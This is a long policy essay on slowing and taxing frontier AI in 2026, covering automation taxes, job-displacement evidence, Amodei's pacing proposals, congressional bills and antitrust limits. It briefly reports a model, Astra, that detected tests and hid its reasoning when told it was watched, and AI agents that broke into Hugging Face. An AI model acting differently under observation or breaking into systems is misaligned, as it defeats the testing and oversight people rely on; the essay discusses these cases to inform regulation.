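Steering is difficult with frontier models because the same model can assist a programmer in one company and replace a programmer in another. A regulator couldn't tell from the model alone which it would do. Taxes on how employers use AI might work better than rules about what developers build, but the government would have to monitor every employer.

Steering also becomes a worse option than redistribution if machines become good enough. Suppose the system that replaces workers now earns $1,000 for its owners and $2 for workers, while the one that assists workers earns $700 and $4. Choosing the second costs the owners $300 and gives the workers an extra $2, which a transfer could deliver for $4 even if half the money were lost along the way. In the newer version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering first rise as technology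 devalues labour, then decline past a critical point, where redistribution should take over. People who expect AI to do nearly all work therefore have less reason to steer it towards helping workers, except to gain time.

### How big a robot tax?

Most economists' estimates of the best tax on automation are low. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, base their estimate on how much robots have changed wages at each level of income. A robot tax narrows wage gaps before income tax, so the government can rely a little less on income tax, which discourages work. But it also deters firms from buying useful robots. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that the best rate for the United States is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot.

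These rates are based partly on a study of robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007, which found that each extra robot per thousand workers cut wages by about 0.4%. Income taxes and benefits already offset part of this effect. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax on robots may fall as robots spread, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot then changes wages less. AI may not follow the same pattern, since industrial robots mostly affected factory work and AI can do many kinds of office work at once.

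*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on wanting more equality. Displaced workers usually recover some of their earnings after they retrain and find new jobs, but they can't borrow against that future income. Suppose waiting a year to automate would cost a company $11,000 and save a worker $10,000 in lost pay. The worker would gladly give up $12,000 of next year's wages for that $10,000 now, and the company could cover its loss by borrowing $11,000 at 5% and repaying $11,550 a year later. Both would gain if the worker could pay the company to wait out of next year's wages, but nobody can write such a contract, so the company automates too soon.

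In their simulation of the American economy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years if the government does nothing. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers whose jobs firms automate gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

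Beraja and Zorzi's earlier version put the gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the details of the model. Paying displaced workers about $20,000 each would help them as much, but the total would far exceed the US budget for its existing programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. The argument also assumes that displaced workers will eventually find better-paid work. If AI permanently eliminates that work, they have no higher future income to borrow against, and a temporary tax only postpones their loss.

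Acemoglu and Lensman's case for decades of slow adoption rests on the chance of a disaster that people can't undo. If job losses are the only concern, however, these estimates support a modest tax on automation for a couple of decades at most. They provide little support for halting the development of stronger models.

### Has AI taken the jobs yet?

AI's visible effect on employment has been small so far. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's research and found no significant impact on the United States as a whole, Fortune (2026) reported in July. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive had forecast that half of junior office jobs could disappear within five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, according to Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025). McCrory's finding doesn't refute that forecast, which has several years to run, but the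 evidence so far doesn't support claims that mass displacement is already under way.

Averages can hide losses among the people in the weakest position. *Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites research that found weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This harm is easy to miss because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. But the weaker growth may not be due to AI, since high interest rates or a slump in one industry can also reduce hiring, and people who start careers in exposed occupations differ from those who don't.

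Adoption is also at an early stage. In May 2026, only 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees and 20% of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI in any part of their business, according to census figures in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. Little displacement at this level of use is weak evidence about what will happen when most firms use much stronger models. RAND cites an estimate that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers among the most affected. This might reduce some kinds of inequality at first, since these workers are well paid.

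The evidence on labour's share of income is no clearer. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, by Korinek for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that output per person in the United States has roughly doubled since 1980 while the median real wage has grown by barely 10%. This shows that governments can leave a gap uncorrected for decades, but it is weak evidence about AI because nearly all of it happened before modern AI. Michel rejects the claim that AI is shifting income from workers to capital. The recent jump in profits comes largely from spending on data centres and chips, and that spending boom could end without AI having replaced many workers.

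AI's effect on employment depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Amodei suggested in May that if AI does 90% of a job, the person can spend all day on the other 10% and become ten times as productive. Employment then stays level only if customers want ten times as much of the work. They might want that much more software, but hardly that many more annual tax returns. By June he was again warning that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

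### What politicians and companies proposed

The idea of taxing AI spread quickly in 2026. In May, Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax was "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). Korinek said that such a tax would raise little money. The two statements are compatible, but the aims of slowing automation and raising revenue conflict, because a tax that persuades firms to keep their workers leaves less AI use to tax. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

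A *token tax* falls on what an AI system produces. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process and that developers usually bill for. Korinek and Lockwood prefer this to a compute tax, provided that only final consumers pay it, not businesses. A law firm that replaces its paralegals with AI would then pay nothing, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax. Such a tax raises revenue without protecting any jobs, and Albrecht fairly points out that it is just a sales tax. Raghuram Rajan, writing in Chicago Booth Review, wants firms to pay it. He would start with a low rate, raise it gradually and give employers a tax credit for retraining workers. Employers could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stays employed.

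RAND's *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes instead that the tax rate on profits rise with profit per employee. A company with $1 million in profit and 100 employees makes $10,000 per worker. If it replaces 90 of them with AI and makes the same profit, that figure rises to $100,000 and the company moves into a higher tax bracket. This has the considerable advantage of not requiring a definition of AI. But it would also raise taxes on firms that never had many employees, and a company could lower its rate by hiring people on very small contracts.

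Politicians have been less specific. In a short statement, *Why We Need to Tax AI*, the Democratic senator Warren (2026) calls for taxing AI and investing in people. Casar wants an AI tax that would slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. Trump has talked of AI companies "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei warned that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", where growth is easy to achieve but hard to share. He asked for better data on job displacement, then for incentives to keep people in work, such as *wage insurance*, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add a basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, ties such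 measures to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures in Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for basic needs, rules that slow displacement |
| Above past peaks | Long-term income support, and perhaps a basic income and new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

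It is sensible to prepare measures before anyone knows how bad the losses will be, and Anthropic admits that some of them have a mixed record. Wage insurance worked well in the United States but less well in Canada and Germany. But taxes on AI companies appear only in the last row, as candidates for further study, and Anthropic would be one of the companies paying them. Korinek, whose research the framework cites, now works at Anthropic. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, so a government that waited for record unemployment before designing a new tax might collect it long after people needed the money.

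The rules in the middle row would slow layoffs but not pace AI development, so a company could obey them and still train a much more dangerous model. Anthropic wants these rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to the others. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, describes an economics paper that finds the same problem among employers and recommends a tax on automation.

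### Money can arrive late

If AI costs a worker $40,000 in wages this year, the government can pay the money back with interest two years later. The payment won't fully compensate a family that has lost its home by then, or replace the purpose that some people find in their work. But most of the loss is reversible, and a government that sets a benefit too low can raise it. Nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic afterwards. Governments can therefore learn by trial and error about AI's effect on wages but not about catastrophic risks, and a good record of correcting inequality would be no reason to expect that they could correct a disaster.

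Paying people later still requires a government with the money and the will to do it. The money may be in a different country from the people who need it. If an American company's AI replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, the profits are taxable mainly in the United States, and American voters have little reason to send that tax revenue abroad. According to a figure Anthropic cites, only 52% of the world's people have any social protection.

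Political support for redistribution may also fade. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that politicians could sustain transfers on the scale needed if much of the workforce could no longer earn a living. Workers have influence partly because employers need their labour and governments need their taxes. If AI reduces both needs, the people who most need redistribution will have less power to demand it, and the owners of AI will have more money to spend on resisting it. Redistribution could then still restore lost income in principle, but not lost political power. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* announces a talk that presents a token tax as a check on this danger.

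This is a good argument for giving people a claim on AI's profits early, while they still have the votes to get one. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public investment funds or personal accounts that hold shares in AI companies. These would pay little if AI has little economic effect and a lot if it transforms the economy, without requiring a new tax at that point. The amounts would be modest at first. A 5% stake in a $2 trillion company is worth about $300 per American. A later government could still try to take the shares back, but it would have to take them from voters who already owned them.

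## What would the slowdown measures proposed in 2026 do?

Most of the measures that companies and politicians proposed for frontier AI in 2026 would apply before a model reaches the public, because some harms can't be repaired. Only some of these measures would slow AI down, though people tend to describe them all that way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates limits on what companies put into development, such as computing power or AI's help with research, from rules that make companies wait longer to release finished models. Limits on inputs slow the growth of capabilities, but release delays do little to slow it, because a company that has to wait six months before selling a model can use it in the meantime to build a better one.

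Amodei's November plan is more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Common Dreams. Its five principles for a federal law are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The law would cover only frontier companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a framework Anthropic published in June limited coverage to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

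### Looking inside the companies

Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Companies would do the assessments themselves, and a bad result wouldn't automatically stop them from proceeding, so the measure would mainly produce information. The timing is useful because it would cover models that haven't been released. Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for commercially released models, but those would have missed the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

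A company might avoid an assessment by training an old model further and not calling the result new. A law could prevent this by requiring an assessment whenever training uses a set amount of computing power or a model does much better on specified tests.

Embedded evaluators would work inside each company all the time. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices. They would look at how companies train models as well as the finished models. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators Altman promised for OpenAI would have the same access as its employees, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

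A recent METR investigation of Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve with deep access to a company. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR added that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The public needs to know this sort of thing, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR find it out.

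Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company may have had good reasons, since details of how AI speeds up research could help rivals speed up theirs. A law could let a government agency see the full report and decide, instead of the company, what to publish.

Evaluators also can't stop anything by themselves. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection was strong against the voluntary evaluators in Amodei's September essay, but it is weaker against the November plan, which would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and would give the government power to act on their findings. A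 slowdown would still need evaluators to show rivals that each company was keeping to the limit.

### Who can stop a model

Under Amodei's plan, government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the company from releasing it, training it or using it internally. Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined process, so that it can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

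Testers often can't tell whether a model is safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When they told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

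A blocking power would have helped in that case only if the law had specified how to handle uncertainty. If the government had to show that a model was dangerous, it probably could not have blocked Astra. If the company had to show that the model was safe, Astra might have had to wait until researchers invented better tests, which could take years. The choice between these rules could affect the pace of AI more than anything else in a testing law, and Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk" doesn't settle it.

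In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports giving government the blocking power. He thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but that this would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

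The government would also need enough testers. The US already has a testing office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode on pacing, puts its funding at just $10 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new releases. It adds that the government could do the tests itself because there are only about five frontier developers, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. A shortage of testers could slow AI by accident if every model had to wait for approval, and would make the law useless if untested models could be released.

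### Six weeks until January

Companies have already tried a few of these measures voluntarily. In September, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The pause was expensive, and OpenAI alone decided when to start and end it.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company wants better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety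 and security projects and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, so the training run that starts in January should produce a better model than the one planned for November would have. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers. If that model would have made research 6% faster, getting it six weeks late would set research back about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the actual delay to dangerous capabilities will be slightly longer than the estimate.

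Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. A six-week delay can be expensive for Anthropic if customers switch to a competitor with a newer model, but still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The delay might also be worthwhile if the new security stops someone from stealing the model, which would prevent a serious danger without slowing AI at all.

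Anthropic told prospective investors in October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. The delay is hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something. An embedded evaluator with access to Anthropic's schedules could check whether it did.

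Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. The pause protects the public from hackers who would use the models, but the company can still use them for its own research. This is a release delay in ChinaTalk's sense, and it slows progress only if lost sales leave the company with less money for research.

Rivals haven't obviously slowed down in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Google had started work on them long before, so they are weak evidence about whether it would match a pause it could verify.

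### Waiting before the next generation

Amodei's speed limit concerns how companies use AI to build better AI. He wants to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Models can't do this yet, but he thinks they may be able to soon. He doesn't object to companies using AI to write code for their AI systems in itself, and notes that they have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its systems.

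Under his proposal, a company that had trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Safety work would be exempt, so the company could use the new model immediately to look for security holes or study alignment. It could also continue capabilities research with its older models. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait that has a similar exemption.

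Lifland's team estimates how much these waits would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If companies kept a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the median delay would be about two weeks for the first and four for the second. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

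A two-week wait could achieve more than a six-week delay in training because it applies again with every new model. Suppose each new model would double the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, the company does only as much work as it could have done in 7 days with the new model, so it loses a week. After four such models, it is four weeks behind. With a 75-day wait, it would be about five months behind.

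The wait would slow progress less if AI contributed less to research. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent speedup comes from AI doing AI research. If so, banning all AI help would cut Anthropic's progress from about 2 times its earlier rate to about 1.2 times, a 40% reduction. The wait would reduce it by less, because it rules out only the newest model. It would slow progress most when models were improving each other very quickly, so it works best as a safeguard for later.

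Companies could avoid the wait, for example by splitting a large improvement into small ones. Lifland generously assumes in his estimate that the wait applies to every improvement, but Amodei's version applies only to significant ones. If a law defined "significant" as a 10% better score on some test, eight successive upgrades of 9% each would nearly double the score without triggering a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

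The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A company might ask its newest model to help make future models follow instructions more reliably. That is alignment research, but it also makes the models more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its work counts as safety research. Under a law, evaluators could read the records of which model did which task, and would at least notice if projects labeled as safety work kept producing large gains in capability. Dropping the exemption would be worse, since companies would have to do safety research with weaker models than they need.

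### How capable is too capable?

Amodei's final principle, pacing, would let an agency such as CAISI set capability thresholds. A company couldn't train or deploy a model beyond a threshold until its safety and security had improved to match. This resembles the moving limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. Pacing could slow AI more than the rest of the plan combined, because it could block a model for years. It could also have no effect, because Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds.

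Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appears in *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, regulators will struggle to tell when a company has reached a threshold. Astra's ability to recognise tests makes this harder. A company could also keep each model below the threshold but run thousands of copies together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, so a limit on what one model can do might not address the danger that worries Amodei most.

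Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities, and nobody would have to decide whether a particular model was safe. Companies could still find methods that do more with the same chips, but the cap would slow that search too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. It would also slow harmless research. Amodei's thresholds would let a company continue as soon as it had made its model safe, which is an advantage if someone can tell when that has happened.

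In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the government first work out how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies went past that level, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. For now, they recommend only preparing to pace research this way, because they want to avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage and aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

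The ban that Sanders and Casar propose also depends on a threshold. It would apply to AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Current models already beat most people at many mental tasks and fail at others, so a court would need a much more precise definition. But a permanent ban would not require anyone to judge whether safety had caught up.

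In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the belief behind Amodei's whole plan, that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate for *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. He also thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead a race to the top encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

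Mowshowitz's doubts apply most directly to the thresholds, because an agency can't require enough safety unless someone knows how much that is. If nobody does, a careful agency would have to keep blocking new models, and Amodei's plan would become the pause that Amodei opposes. But Mowshowitz agrees with him that a federal law should let states pass stricter laws, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they obey the federal law.

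### Three bills

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tests, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Tests against binding federal safety standards |
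| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Limits on growth in capabilities | None | None | The regulator can set them |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most discretion. The original version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed would have faced civil or criminal penalties. This power would have applied only in emergencies, and a regulator might not recognise one in time. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the July bill did not require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version.

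Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The requirement would give companies a strong reason to satisfy the testers, since uncertainty would count against release. But a company waiting for approval could still use its new model to build the next one, so the bill could protect the public from a dangerous product without slowing the research that leads to more dangerous ones.

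The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is the only bill that directly addresses pacing. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what they put into developing models. It could choose something like Lifland's compute cap or Amodei's waiting period. It could also require some level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so a company couldn't hide a dangerous model by not releasing it.

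The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they have failed to take reasonable care. To hold OpenAI liable for the break-in at Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have to show under Amodei's rule that OpenAI had been careless, but under the Act it might need to show only that OpenAI's models broke in without OpenAI intending it.

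The biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take 18 months to come into effect. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules wouldn't apply to companies until July 2028. Amodei's warning about agents that could take over much of the internet covers roughly March to September 2027, before those rules would apply. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately after the Act passed, but the regular tests would not yet have begun.

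### The laws that already exist

California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing before SB 53 passed, explained that it and the other state bills that followed the veto put more weight on transparency and less on liability. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they secure their models, and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

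SB 53 gives no official the power to delay a model. A company must follow the safety framework it has published, so in principle a promise to stop training under certain conditions would be enforceable. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped such a promise in February 2026. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

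The law's reporting rules also have gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count some events as safety incidents only if they cause death, injury or property loss, though the laws also cover models that deceive their developers to evade control. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, might not qualify unless the models had also deceived OpenAI.

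The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's recent rate of sales, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model in the EU.

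This is the strongest existing law against releasing a dangerous model, but it mainly controls access to the European market. It sets no general limit on how fast capabilities grow, and a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it for research in California. The prospect of losing European customers might still make companies more careful before they train a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which would give regulators a clearer picture of the risks but would not limit the pace of development.

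The White House has tried a voluntary agreement instead of a law. In September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord has four layers of oversight. Under it, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should see that the company fixes any problems.

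These checks might have caught the Hugging Face break-in sooner. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or method of testing, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply. The government has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which makes the accord a little firmer. The accord still doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI.

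### Is a short delay worth having?

A slowdown of a few months may be too short. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. The proposed wait also looks short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would add three and a half to five months before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Adding a year would take a wait of about seven months, if the effect grew in proportion to the wait.

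A common rule would make longer delays possible. As 80,000 Hours explains, a company that holds back alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Suppose a company is three months ahead and each new model would double its research speed. If it alone waits 75 days before using each new model in research, it loses about 37 days each time, and its lead is gone after three models. If every frontier company has to wait, the leader can stay in front and the others don't fall further behind. A company could then support a seven-month wait that it would not risk alone.

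This is a good argument for replacing voluntary delays with law, but it doesn't show that any particular delay is long enough. A common rule would also affect companies unequally. A company that relies heavily on AI for its research would lose more than one that relies on human researchers. A company that had just finished a much better model might have to wait while a rival caught up.

Short delays can still be useful. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day experiment is a good way to practise a method that companies may later need for much longer. Companies could learn how to separate safety work from capabilities research, and evaluators could learn which records to check. How companies use the time also matters. If a company doubles the number of people working on safety, it may achieve nearly as much in four months as it would have in eight. If Congress adopts a waiting period, the agency's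 power to extend it could therefore matter more than whether it starts at 60 days or 90.

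## Can regulators steer without protecting incumbents or losing ground abroad?

If a law slowed every frontier company at once, none of them would have to choose between caution and keeping up. But some of the companies it would cover are asking for it, and critics suspect they want protection from competitors. Other critics doubt that regulators understand AI well enough to set its pace. Others expect China to overtake the United States while American companies slow down.

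### Who gains from a slowdown?

Large companies can usually afford regulation better than small ones. Suppose testing, security and paperwork cost any AI developer $20 million a year. That would be 40% of revenue for a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million, but 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, predicts that such costs will strangle young companies. It also raises the possibility that the real target is open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

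Size thresholds deal with most of this problem. Anthropic's June framework would exempt developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. In the example, a company that had just reached $500 million would pay 4% of its revenue, which is noticeable but not ruinous. Open-weight models are harder to accommodate because some of their developers are large and the weights can't be recalled once published. Even a fair rule might stop companies from publishing the strongest models.

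Thresholds don't address the magazine's other charge, that pacing would create a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to hold back so they all make more money. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on developing better models. A company that halved its spending alone would fall behind and lose customers, but if both did, each would save $10 billion a year without falling behind the other. They would save that money even if the slowdown made nobody safer, and their customers would wait longer for better models.

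The American Conservative finds a precedent in the Great Depression, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. Swope's plan also had a size threshold, covering only firms with at least 50 employees. The magazine also says that railway companies lobbied for published rates, which let a cartel catch any member that secretly charged less. Evaluators who checked whether each AI company kept to an agreed pace would do much the same job.

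The resemblance to a cartel is real, but it doesn't settle whether the public would lose. Dye factories on a river might agree to make less dye just to raise their profits, and the fishery would still be better off. A cartel is bad for the public when the lost output would have been worth more than the harm from producing it, and people disagree about whether that is true of frontier AI.

The details of a proposal are some evidence of the motives behind it. A company that only wanted to save money would have little use for an agency that could block its models, or for a duty to disclose its own accidents, and Amodei has asked for both. But he also wants developers to be liable only when they have been careless, which would suit Anthropic well. The American Conservative mentions the old idea of an alliance between bootleggers and Baptists, in which some people support a rule on moral grounds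 and others because they profit from it, and Amodei could easily have both motives.

### Slowing down alone

Sacks says the companies can simply slow down. In the post that Townhall reproduced, he also told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He is right that no law stops a company from training its next model later, and both companies have delayed a model.

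How much a company achieves by stopping alone depends on how many others are close behind. Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly. But Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that one overtook another on some test every week. If Baasch is closer to the truth, a company that stops for six months may find several rivals ahead of it when it resumes, and the public will face much the same danger from their models.

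Even in a duopoly, each company needs some assurance about the other, because one firm's restraint doesn't bind its rival. Sacks seems to accept this, since he suggests that the two companies could avoid superintelligence by jointly deciding not to build it. But antitrust law may forbid the two leading competitors from agreeing not to build a product.

### What competitors may agree on

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Courts judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A pacing agreement, in which companies coordinate how fast they develop AI, could fall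 into either group. Companies face much less legal risk if they invest in safety research together but each set their own timetable for development.

Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust cases than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

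Sharing technical information is less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers how far that reasoning applies to AI. That article and Holland & Knight's guide together suggest roughly these limits.

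| What AI companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides separately to slow down | Little or none |
| Share signs of attack, model weaknesses, incident reports and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Test models or fund safety research together | Depends on the details |
| Discuss release dates, training budgets or planned capabilities | High |
| Agree to slow the growth of capabilities | Very high, and possibly illegal *per se* |

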